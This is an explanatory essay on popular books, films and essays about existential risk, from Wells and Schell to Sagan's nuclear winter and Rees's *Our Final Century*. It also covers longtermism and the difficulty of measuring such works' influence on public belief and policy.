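# Popular books, films and podcasts about existential risk, and what they changed

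## What existential risk means and how a book or film could change minds

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence are the man-made dangers that writers on the subject discuss most, and asteroids and supervolcanoes are the best-known natural ones. Since the early 1980s, scientists, philosophers and film-makers have tried to draw public attention to these dangers. Some wrote books for general readers, such as Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003), Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Others made documentaries, podcasts and disaster films. Many hoped to change what people believed or what governments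 did, but it is hard to tell how far they succeeded. Sales figures are not enough to judge by, because people who buy a book about the end of the world are unlikely to be representative of the public.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why "existential catastrophe" cannot simply mean extinction. Humanity will die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down, and extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision today. The worry is about extinction that comes too early. The term also has to cover some futures in which people survive. If civilisation collapsed and the survivors never rebuilt it, or if a worldwide tyranny took hold and never ended, people would still exist, but almost everything they might have achieved would be out of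 reach.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, which humanity might survive and recover from. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, note that wars and plagues have caused destruction on this scale more than once. They left the boundary vague on purpose, but said that a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would count, and one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not.

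Suppose that a nuclear war kills half of the eight billion people now alive. That would be a global catastrophe far worse than any in recorded history, but whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on what happens after the war, which is the hardest part to foresee. If the survivors rebuild over the next few centuries, it is not existential, because humanity's long-term prospects remain more or less intact. If humanity never recovers, the same war is an existential catastrophe, even though it did not cause extinction.

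Authors' probability estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same event and the same period. Someone who gives a 50% chance of a disaster that sets civilisation back may be no more pessimistic than someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction.

### Longtermism and effective altruism

How much worse a catastrophe would be if humanity never recovered depends on how much the distant future counts. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Most "long-term" policy looks decades or perhaps a century ahead, while longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*). The philosopher William MacAskill coined the word in 2017. Steele (2022), in *'Longtermism'*, describes how it suddenly made headlines when he published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022.

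Strong longtermism makes the long-term future the top priority, while ordinary longtermism, sometimes called weak longtermism, makes it one priority among several. MacAskill first used "longtermism" to mean the strong version. He later used it for the weaker claim, partly because he expected the public to find that claim attractive and to push back against the strong one. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the strong version both as a claim about what people ought to do and as a claim about value, namely that in the most important decisions people face today, most of the value of the best options comes from their effects in the far future.

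Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) set out the arithmetic behind the argument for general readers in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They suppose that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so 10<sup>17</sup> people would live in that time. Multiplying by 0.1% gives an expected 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, future lives. A war that killed everyone instead of half of humanity would cause four billion more deaths and, on these figures, would also prevent 25,000 times that many future lives.

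Some readers may doubt that anybody can predictably affect so distant a future. The three philosophers reply that extinction is permanent, so lowering its probability has lasting effects. Others may deny that it is a loss if good lives never begin. The philosophers concede that on this view extinction "would not be so bad", but they think longtermism still holds because people can also influence how well future lives go. A reader can leave these questions open and still worry about existential risk, since a substantial chance of extinction this century would threaten people who are already alive.

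Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, dates the name to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people involved in the new Centre for Effective Altruism, including him and Ord, chose it. The movement is not the same as longtermism. *Effective altruism in depth*, its online introduction, gives malaria nets and the campaign against factory farming as examples of its work, alongside pandemics and AI. Its reputation suffered badly when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by its most prominent champion, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed and a court convicted him of fraud. In August 2026, Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, described the movement as still recovering and said it could receive a great deal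 of new money from people who own shares in AI companies.

### Five kinds of effect

A popular work can have several quite different effects, and its admirers tend to cite whichever looks best. It helps to keep five apart:

- Reach is how many people bought, read, watched or heard something.
- Awareness is how many people know of the work or of the danger it describes. Surveys usually capture claimed awareness, the share of respondents who say they have heard of something, before any check that they have.
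- Belief about probability is how likely people think the catastrophe is within a stated period.
- Priority is how much attention or money people think the problem deserves compared with other problems.
- Uptake is the use of an idea by officials, legislators or other influential people in speeches, reports, laws or spending.

A work can succeed at one of these stages and fail at the next, or skip some altogether. Publishers can count the copies they sell but not the copies people read. The effective altruism newsletter, which has more than 60,000 subscribers, gives people a free book for signing up, and accepting a free book doesn't show much interest in reading it. Awareness can far exceed reach, since many people know a film only from its trailer or an author only from an interview. Awareness doesn't always bring agreement either, because someone can understand that an author predicts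 disaster and think the prediction absurd.

Psychologists have studied the less obvious gap between belief and priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports how people in the United States and China said they would regard human extinction within the next 100 years. In the first American sample, 68.6% said it would be bad, 6.5% said good and 24.9% said neither. The Chinese answers were nearly the same. So even if an author convinced all these people that extinction was likely, about three in ten would still have to be persuaded that it was bad.

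People who think human extinction would be bad may still not rank it where a longtermist would. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants agreed that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More of them did see it as uniquely bad when the question concerned an animal species. Longtermist authors consider existential risk more important than other enormous disasters because of the difference between extinction and recoverable near-extinction, so they have to win a moral argument as well as defend a forecast. A reader who accepts only the forecast may reasonably conclude that all large disasters deserve more attention.

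Some critics have the opposite worry, that warnings about distant, speculative risks work too well and draw concern away from current harms. But in a study by Hoes and Gilardi, reported in the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), narratives about existential risk from AI made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms. Funding two causes from the same budget is harder than worrying about both, and the review rightly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

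Public concern is a poor guide to what governments do. Few people doubt that pandemics happen and are terrible. Yet according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the United States has spent around $8 billion a year on preventing them and around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism, even though COVID-19 alone killed more than 21 million people worldwide and terrorism killed about 500,000 in fifty years. Governments can also take up a book's ideas with little public support if an influential adviser reads it. And an official who quotes a book may have made the decision before reading it.

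### Telling persuasion from self-selection

Even if concern rises after a book appears, the book may have had little to do with it. *Effective altruism in depth* credits *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI, with helping to "pave the way" for the later books, reporting and documentaries that brought the subject to global attention. Perhaps it did, but AI systems also improved enormously over the same years, and journalists would presumably have noticed that without the book. We can't tell from the order of events alone which explanation is right.

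Self-selection bias is a harder problem. People who choose a book, film or talk already differ from those who do not. The same bias affects surveys. MacAskill cites a 2017 survey of 1,843 members of the effective altruism community in which 56.5% described effective altruism as a moral duty or obligation, but he warns in a note that anyone could choose to answer. People with a strong sense of duty may also be more likely to fill in long questionnaires.

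Comparing viewers with non-viewers is the cheapest of the usual study designs, but it can be badly misleading. In an invented example, 200 people in a panel of 1,000 watch a new documentary about human extinction. A month later, researchers ask the whole panel whether extinction this century is a serious possibility. Of the 200 viewers, 140 (70%) say yes, compared with 240 (30%) of the 800 non-viewers. The gap of 40 percentage points makes the film look extremely persuasive.

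But the researchers had also asked the same people the question a month before the release, when 132 of the 200 future viewers, or 66%, said yes. They probably watched because they were already worried. The share of viewers who said yes moved by four points, and nearly all of the gap was there before anyone saw the film.

Surveying the same people before and after is thus a large improvement, but it cannot by itself rule out other causes. Suppose an alarming story about a new virus filled the news in the same weeks. The number of non-viewers saying yes rose from 216 (27%) to 240 (30%), or three points. If the news affected the viewers equally, the film accounts for only one point of their four-point rise, or two people out of 200. But worried people may follow such news more closely than others do, so it may have affected the viewers more, and the film may have had no effect. Had the researchers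 surveyed only the viewers, they would have credited the film with all four points.

Random assignment deals with both problems. Researchers randomly choose who sees the film and who sees something else, so if the groups are large enough, prior worry is about equal in each, and outside news reaches both. If the groups later differ, the film is very probably the cause. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, used this design with short texts. Software gave each participant one of four passages: a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The *WIRED* article served as the baseline. Because that group also read about AI, a difference between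 it and the others would reflect the warnings and not just reading about AI.

The design has weaknesses as a way to measure what a book did in the world. A five-minute passage is a poor substitute for a book that somebody chose, spent ten hours with and argued about at dinner. Opinions that shift straight after reading may shift back within weeks, so the result depends heavily on when the researchers ask. The experiment also leaves out the launch campaign (coordinated pre-orders, interviews, articles, videos and events), which may reach many more people than the book does. Outside the laboratory, that publicity also distorts simpler comparisons of readers with non-readers. If non-readers have absorbed the argument from a podcast, they will resemble readers, and the book will seem to have had less effect than it did.

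Researchers can seldom use a lottery to test whether a work influenced policy, and the evidence is mostly documents and testimony. It helps to know whether a minister cited the work, what she had said on the subject before it appeared, and who else was telling her the same thing at the time.

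## Books and essays on human extinction before 2003

Writers were warning general readers about human extinction more than a century before Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003. In an 1894 newspaper article, *The Extinction of Man*, H. G. Wells attributed people's disbelief to "the excessive egotism of the human animal" and reminded them that other creatures had ruled the land or sea without a rival and then died out. His candidates to succeed humanity included giant crabs, octopus-like sea creatures and ants, and he also considered the threat of a new plague. He proposed no remedy and wanted only for readers to admit that extinction could happen.

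### Russell and Asimov

The hydrogen bomb made human extinction a political question. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of extinction in a BBC radio talk that reached more than six million listeners, according to McMaster University's *Man's Peril*. As The New York Review of Books recounts, he and Albert Einstein then issued a manifesto about the risk of "universal death".

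Russell (1961) made the case again in a cheap paperback, *Has Man a Future?*. An editor at Penguin had suggested the book and asked for 35,000 words. *BRACERS Record Detail for 127226* (Russell Archives, 2015) summarises a letter in which Russell told another publisher, Stanley Unwin, that he had to accept because he wanted to spread understanding of nuclear war "as widely as possible". He thought a catastrophic nuclear war was highly likely within ten years unless governments did something radical, and he wanted an international government to make up for the failures of national ones. Curnow (2002), in *Bertrand Russell, 'Has Man a Future?'*, points out that governments did nothing radical and the war did not happen. That counts against Russell's estimate, though ten years without a war can't show that the danger was small.

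One early reviewer apparently wanted more about the reform of society. Russell replied that an American bomb test at Bikini in March 1954 had persuaded him there was no time for long-term solutions. He wrote, in a letter also held in the Russell Archives, that if a man is dropping lighted matches on heaps of T.N.T., you stop him without waiting for "vast schemes of social reform". This argument is a little inconsistent with a call for international government.

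Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) widened the subject beyond nuclear war. According to Kirkus Reviews, it sorted disasters into five classes by how much they would destroy. The first class would make the whole universe hostile to life, the second would strike the solar system, and the third the Earth. The fourth would destroy only the human race, and the fifth would wreck civilisation and leave a few survivors in misery. Asimov was fairly optimistic, because the largest disasters were extremely far off and he thought people could avoid most of the near ones if they chose to.

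Asimov classified catastrophes by how much they destroy, regardless of whether anyone recovers. A collapse of civilization, his fifth class, might therefore be existential or might mean a terrible few centuries. He also gave no moral argument for treating human extinction, his fourth class, as far worse than such a collapse, though Jonathan Schell gave one in 1982.

### Jonathan Schell's second death

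Jonathan Schell was a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, which ran his argument in three parts in February 1982. Knopf published it as a book, *The Fate of the Earth*, on 26 April. *Time* called it a "highbrow blockbuster" in a review two weeks before it went on sale.

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) first considered the physical effects of a full-scale nuclear war. The world had about fifty thousand warheads, with a combined yield 1.6 million times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Even so, he thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that blast, fire and radiation would kill everyone. He feared ecological collapse more. Large nuclear explosions create oxides of nitrogen and carry them into the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone. The extra ultraviolet light might blind animals, scald crops and kill ocean species at the base of the food chain, and these effects would interact in ways nobody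 could predict. Schell concluded that such a war could cause human extinction, but he acknowledged that extinction was not certain, because the war might never come, the two sides might not use all their weapons, or the ecosphere might prove resilient.

Several critics thought that Schell had still overstated the danger. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, an unpublished paper by an Australian peace activist, objected that Schell's ozone studies assumed large bombs that both superpowers were replacing with warheads of less than a megaton. These smaller warheads do more damage on the ground for their size but put little nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. Martin added that sunlight at the equator passes through only about half as much ozone as it does at middle latitudes, yet people there are not known to go blind more often. In his worst case, the direct effects of the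 war killed about 500 million people and famine killed perhaps several hundred million more, leaving some 4 billion alive. Cohen was on the opposite side of the nuclear debate, having spent his career designing and analysing nuclear weapons, but his *Irresponsible Warnings* made a similar complaint about outdated giant bombs.

Martin thought that 500 million deaths were reason enough to disarm, and that frightening people with extinction was more likely to paralyse them than to make them act. Schell thought this missed what was special about extinction. He asked readers to compare two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, nobody dies early, but an otherwise harmless substance sterilises everyone, and the species dies out within a lifetime or so.

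In the sterilisation case, humanity ends without the billions of early deaths that nuclear extinction would also involve. Schell called the end of humanity the second death, the death of mankind, and thought it in a sense greater than those billions of deaths because it cancels all future generations. "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth," he wrote. He drew on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a common world, made up of the institutions, arts and sciences that people inherit and pass on, which survives an individual's death but would end with extinction.

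In *The End of the Future*, a review for the London Review of Books, McMahan (1982) considered several reasons Schell gave for why it is so important that future people exist, and thought none of them sufficient. Schell said that the living would find love, art and politics emptier if they expected to be the last generation. McMahan agreed, but said that other things can spoil people's lives as badly without being as terrible as extinction. Schell also said that people should be born for their own sakes, because they would have the chance to be glad of it.

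McMahan tested this second answer with a thought experiment. Suppose humanity could either live only on Earth or also settle another planet, which would double the number of people who ever lived. Staying on Earth would deny life to about as many people as extinction would. If the whole objection to extinction is that good lives never begin, failing to settle the planet is just as bad. McMahan doubted that Schell would accept this. Someone who adds up expected future lives might well accept it, but Schell seems to have cared about human history continuing, and he never quite explained why that should outweigh everything else.

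### A fraction of infinity

Schell then argued that the mere possibility of extinction created a duty to act. In what he called a mathematical analogy, he reasoned that the risk of extinction may be fractional but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that although possible and certain extinction are quite different scientifically, "morally they are the same", so people must treat nuclear weapons as though their use would certainly end the species.

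This argument is close to Pascal's wager, which holds that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to try to believe in God, and it has the same flaw. Suppose one policy leaves a 10% chance of extinction and another leaves 1%. If extinction is an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite under both policies, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer one. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017), an early draft about climate change, illustrates the general problem with an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes for a hamburger may still end up believing in God, so going for the hamburger also has infinite expected value.

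Rendall solves this problem by treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss. The policy with the 1% risk then carries a tenth of the expected loss from extinction, and even a small risk can justify a great deal of effort. The drawback is that the argument again depends on probabilities, which Schell had hoped to do without. In 1982, nobody could say how likely a nuclear war was or how likely it was to kill everyone.

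Schell argued that destroying nuclear weapons would not be enough, because people would still know how to make them and the losing side in any war would be tempted to rebuild them. He therefore wanted every country to give up its conventional arms as well, surrender its sovereignty and settle disputes through a new political system, whose design he left to others.

The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983), writing in Partisan Review, asked how a world authority would stop ethnic or ideological groups from secretly rearming. He suggested it might need a police force "of totalitarian reach and proportions". This is a difficulty for Schell's reasoning, because a permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. If a small chance of an unlimited loss rules out keeping the weapons, it could equally rule out a world government.

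Reviewers also thought Schell had been unfair to nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Schell argued that the threat was not credible because a country already in ruins would have no rational motive to strike back. McMahan replied that an attacker might still fear revenge. Wrong, who thought nuclear weapons had probably prevented a third world war, complained that Schell had moved from describing the worst possible war to assuming that it was the likely one. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected to making survival an absolute value, since people who do so are "likely to get that value and little else", in a line that Kirkus Reviews quoted from his book on nuclear ethics. Schell acknowledged that people also want freedom and justice, but his arithmetic gave them no weight.

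According to Martin, most reviewers praised the book's account of what the bombs would do and dismissed its politics. But Wrong described the book as "almost instantly a scriptural text" for the peace movement, and some protest groups named themselves after it.

It is much less clear that Schell changed many minds. A month after the serial, Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* reported that some 40 new books on nuclear issues were due out that year. Later in 1982 Time estimated that about 250 were available, more than ten times as many as a decade earlier, and attributed the increase mostly to Reagan officials who had talked of winning a nuclear war. The American campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons had already begun in 1980. Wrong knew several people who said that the book had converted them to immediate disarmament, but he suspected "that they had long been inclined to it". Nobody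 seems to have surveyed Schell's readers before they read him.

### Carl Sagan and the nuclear winter

Schell had said that any list of the effects of nuclear war was probably incomplete, and within months the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks identified another. They calculated in 1982 that smoke from the resulting fires could block sunlight for several months. Martin reported their finding but expected the smoke to cause regional famines, not extinction.

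The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom millions of Americans knew from his television series *Cosmos*, worked with Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack to estimate how much smoke and dust various nuclear wars would put into the atmosphere and how far temperatures would fall as a result. In many of their scenarios, with several thousand megatons exploded, average light levels dropped to a few per cent of normal and temperatures on land fell to between −15°C and −25°C. A war of only 100 megatons could have similar effects if the bombs set fire to enough cities. The scientists called the result a nuclear winter.

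Sagan told the public about the nuclear winter findings before the scientific paper came out. His article "The Nuclear Winter" appeared on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, and a conference for the press and public opened in Washington the next day. He then joined the panel discussion that followed the television broadcast of *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The journal *Science* published the paper on 23 December. In his defence, other scientists had gone over the findings at a closed meeting that April, and he believed that the public had an urgent interest in them.

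He wrote for a different audience in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*, a journal that officials and diplomats read. He argued that a nuclear winter might set in above a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, and that the superpowers should cut their arsenals until they could not cross it. He also quantified Schell's second death. If the population stayed steady and humanity lasted ten million years, some 500 trillion people were still to come. By that measure, extinction was about a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. Unlike Schell's infinity, this figure could be multiplied by a probability, and longtermists have argued in much the same way since.

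The climate calculation was cruder than the publicity suggested. The model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds to move the smoke and no oceans to keep the land warm. The paper acknowledged these limits, but readers of *Parade* could hardly have judged how much they mattered. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a three-dimensional model with oceans and seasons. They put the global apocalyptic conclusions at "a vanishingly low level of probability", although they still expected serious damage to harvests. The same year, the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel complained in *Nature* about the field's lack of scientific integrity.

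Later research gave more support to Sagan's climate predictions. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model and found that the smoke could rise higher and stay up for about a decade, causing summer frosts in major farming regions. How much smoke burning cities would produce remains uncertain, and even a severe nuclear winter would fall some way short of killing everyone. Sagan was right to take the smoke seriously, but he presented an early estimate too confidently.

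### John Leslie and the doomsday argument

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996, after the Cold War. He surveyed a much longer list of dangers, including engineered diseases, asteroids, nanotechnology, intelligent machines and physics experiments that might go wrong. He also discussed the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that people should expect humanity to end sooner than they otherwise would. The argument requires no knowledge of any particular danger.

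One urn holds ten balls numbered 1 to 10, and another holds a thousand numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that number was one in ten with the first urn and one in a thousand with the second, so the ball is a hundred times as likely to have come from the first urn, a probability of about 99%.

The doomsday argument treats a person's place in the order of human births like the number on the ball. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 20 trillion and, based on the known dangers, you give the early end a 10% chance. If you are equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, your place in the order is a hundred times more probable if the total is 200 billion. The early end then gets a weight of 10 (0.1 × 100) against 0.9 for the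 late one, so its probability rises from 10% to about 92%.

Most people who encounter this argument feel certain that it is wrong but disagree about why. One objection is that an ancient Roman could have used it to predict humanity's end and would have been wrong. Leslie answered that a few people who live unusually early must always reach the wrong conclusion, but that most people who reason this way will be right.

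A more serious objection starts from the fact that you exist. If a hundred times as many people will ever live, you were arguably a hundred times more likely to be one of them. That raises the weight of the late end from 0.9 to 90, and against a weight of 10 for the early end, the probability of the early end returns to 10%. Philosophers call the extra premise the self-indication assumption. It has an uncomfortable consequence, since anyone who accepts it should be almost sure, without looking at any evidence, that the universe contains an enormous number of people. The dispute is still open. Leslie conceded that the doomsday argument is weaker if the world is not deterministic and nothing yet settles how many people there will be.

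His own estimate, based on judgement rather than a formula, was about a 30% chance of extinction within five centuries. That is about 7% per century if the risk were constant.

### Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*

Some technologists, as well as philosophers, worried about new technologies. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. The essay drew attention partly because Joy had helped to build the software and networks that the magazine's readers relied on, and they were used to hearing from technologists who expected the future to be wonderful.

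He was afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, but he expected that small groups would one day be able to misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge and a computer. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a self-replicating machine can also copy itself and keep spreading after its maker has lost control of it.

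Joy proposed relinquishment, by which he meant that societies should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and even stop seeking certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Schell had thought that relinquishment could not work for nuclear physics because science is "a tide that can only rise". Joy could answer that much of the knowledge he feared did not exist yet. But he still had to explain who would enforce the ban, and how researchers could tell in advance which discoveries to avoid when the same genetics might cure diseases. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, two writers on technology and society, replied that he had predicted how the technology would advance but left out the laws, institutions and public resistance that would shape it.

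Joy relied on the philosopher Leslie for the size of the risk. He told his readers that Leslie had put the chance of human extinction at 30% or more, but didn't mention that the estimate covered the next five centuries. A reader could easily have taken it for a forecast about their own lifetime. Rees drew on both men three years later, and was careful to give a date for his own odds.

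## Our Final Century, 2003: Martin Rees's even odds for civilisation

In *Our Final Century*, which reached British shops on 1 May 2003, Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the twenty-first century. Rees was a Cambridge cosmologist, Britain's Astronomer Royal since 1995 and the author of several popular books about the universe. He was not estimating the chance of extinction, although his publishers told readers that he was. His odds therefore can't be compared directly with Leslie's 30% chance of extinction within five centuries, even though they sound far gloomier.

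### Terror and error

Schell and Sagan had feared what the governments of two superpowers might do. Rees thought nuclear weapons would always be a threat but, like Joy, expected new technology to put comparable power into far more hands. Shortly before the book came out, Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined a world with "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. He suspected that such a world was too unstable ever to come about, but expected that long before then millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. Even "a fanatic or weirdo" with the mindset of someone who designs computer viruses could do it without a terrorist network.

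This argument works even if people become no more malicious. Suppose that one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. If a hundred people have the means, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of them would do it. If five million have the means, about five would.

Rees worried most about engineered pathogens. King (2003), in *Worst possible scenarios*, retells his example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members went to Africa in the 1990s to look for the Ebola virus and failed to find it. A later cult might be able to make the virus in a home laboratory from ingredients bought online. Rees was nearly as worried about accidents by well-meaning researchers. In 2002 he publicly staked $1,000 that by 2020 an accidental or deliberate release would kill a million people, a bet that the psychologist Steven Pinker later took up. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century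 by Martin Rees*, a review for The Independent, writes that Rees hoped to lose the bet but expected to win.

A million deaths would be a disaster but would not end civilisation by themselves. Rees thought fear of further attacks that nobody could prevent might spread until society "corrodes and regresses". A decade later, Rees (2014) argued in *The world in 2050 and beyond* that modern societies could break down once a pandemic overwhelmed their hospitals, which would happen while the death rate was still a fraction of 1%. COVID-19 partly tested this. It killed roughly 0.3% of the world's population and overwhelmed hospitals in many places, yet societies kept functioning. An attacker who could strike again might cause more panic, but the pandemic suggests that Rees underestimated how much disruption people can cope with.

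He also discussed much less likely dangers, such as "grey goo", in which microscopic machines copy themselves out of whatever they can find until they have consumed the living world. Rees admitted the odds were remote, but compared the problem to Pascal's wager and said people should multiply the tiny probability by the number of deaths, which might be everyone. In *End of the world?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Park put the probability at zero, which would make the result zero however many people might die. He pointed out that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they stop multiplying when the local food runs out.

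Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started its new particle collider in 2000, some physicists raised the possibility that the collisions could destroy the Earth. Scientists agreed that this was extremely unlikely. Rees asked who should decide about experiments that have a real scientific purpose but carry "a very tiny risk of an utterly calamitous outcome". The physicists had the most to gain, while everyone else would share the risk, most of them without having heard of it. Park dismissed grey goo, but he thought this question was the most important one in the book.

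### How far to restrain research

Rees asked for "a circumspect attitude" towards innovations with even a small chance of catastrophe, and for researchers to consider how others might misuse their work. Bill Joy had gone further and wanted scientists to give up whole fields. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, Rees explained why he thought stronger measures would be difficult. Scientists can't predict how people will apply a discovery, and the same discovery often has both good and harmful uses, so societies can't avoid the risks without losing the benefits. Even if everyone agreed that an application was too dangerous, a worldwide ban would be very hard to enforce.

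Rees returned to the question of enforcement in 2014. He was encouraged that biologists in the 1970s had called for a pause in certain genetic experiments and drawn up guidelines. But the research community had since become much larger, more international and more commercial, and he expected that people somewhere would break any new rules, as they break drug laws.

Rees also recommended narrowing the gap between rich and poor, and warned that people might have to tolerate a level of surveillance once found only in police states. Both ideas follow from his argument, since a fairer world might contain fewer people who want to do harm, and surveillance might catch some of the rest. But if one determined person can cause a disaster, a policy that stops 99% of such people still fails, and Rees offered little that could do better. The most he could reasonably hope for was to make a disaster less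 likely in any given year.

### From "our present civilization" to "our species"

The sentence that made the book famous, which Park quotes in full, puts the odds that "our present civilization on Earth" will last until 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty". In the Vision interview, Rees explained that he meant a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

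Even these two versions differ, since civilisation might recover from a setback on that scale. The chance of extinction could be far smaller than the chance of either. If one in ten of the disasters Rees had in mind killed everyone, a 50% chance of disaster would mean a 5% chance of extinction.

His publishers ignored the distinction between civilisation and the species. Basic Books' description of the American edition, *Our Final Hour* (2003), kept nearly all of his wording but replaced "our present civilization on Earth" with "our species". Heinemann's description of the British hardback also gave "our species" a 50/50 chance. The American paperback, published a year later, used "humanity".

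Rees originally called the book *Our Final Century?* and still used the question mark in an essay two weeks before publication. He recalled that his British publisher deleted it, and that the Americans changed the title to *Our Final Hour* because, he joked, "Americans seek instant gratification". Without the question mark, the British title reads like a prediction. One British subtitle was *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, and another was *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. The listing for *Our Final Century* (2004) at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees later co-founded, includes both a subtitle about civilisation and one about the human race.

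Some journalists had misreported Rees's odds for civilisation as odds of human survival before the British edition was on sale. Walker (2003), in *Sir Martin Rees: Prophet of doom?*, a BBC profile, gave "the human race" a 50/50 chance, and King wrote "humankind" in The Spectator a month later. Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, also wrote "humankind" but added "at least without one or more major catastrophes", which is closer to what Rees meant. Some later coverage repeated the mistake. Illing (2018), in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, correctly wrote "civilization", but Salon (2018) ran another site's account of the interview the same day with "humanity". The Economist (2019) wrote that Rees had put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50%. A podcast summary on the Cambridge centre's own website has the same error.

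Rees was partly responsible. Straight after giving the odds for civilisation, he wrote that technology could foreclose life's "human and posthuman future", so a hurried reader could easily take the odds to cover both. The New Statesman also took the headline of its interview with him (Lambert 2022) from his own words, "This could be our last century on Earth".

### What the number rested on

Rees surveyed the dangers and made a judgement of the odds, which Turney called "pretty much guesswork". He published no calculation, but headline writers liked to say that he "calculates" the odds. Brothers Judd, a book-review site, lists a 2004 *Scientific American* profile with that verb in its summary, and Bible Study Tools' *Fear, Apocalypse* summarises a Reuters story in which he "calculates" that the odds of an apocalyptic disaster had risen from 20% a century earlier to about 50%.

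In the Vision interview, Rees said that his 50-50 odds showed he was "very open-minded" about how the century would go. If that is all they show, they contain very little information. Someone who knows nothing and sees two possible outcomes, survival and collapse, might give each 50%. If the same person then splits collapse into temporary and permanent, each outcome gets a third, and the chance of survival falls to 33% although nothing about the world has changed.

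Rees had some reasons for his pessimism. He noted that President Kennedy was said to have put the odds of disaster during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "between one in three and evens". Two crises that dangerous in a century, at one in three each, would give a 56% chance of at least one nuclear war. But Kennedy's figure, like Rees's, was a guess, and not every nuclear war would end civilisation.

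It is hard to know how to act on Rees's even odds. Spread evenly over the century, they come to a risk of about 0.7% a year, which is surely enough to justify a serious look at the dangers. But they don't help anyone choose between vaccines, arms control and laboratory inspections, because that choice depends on how much of the risk each would remove. Events also can't easily prove Rees wrong, since even odds are consistent with civilisation doing well in 2100. His $1,000 bet was easier to test because it named an event and a year.

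### The 2003 reviews

Crispin Tickell, a former diplomat who wrote about the environment, disputed the odds more directly than the other British reviewers. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell (2003) quoted the sentence about civilisation accurately and said he had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people recognised the problems. He noted that fanatics had predicted the end of the world since biblical times. He thought pollution, climate change and the loss of species were getting worse but did not threaten the survival of civilisation.

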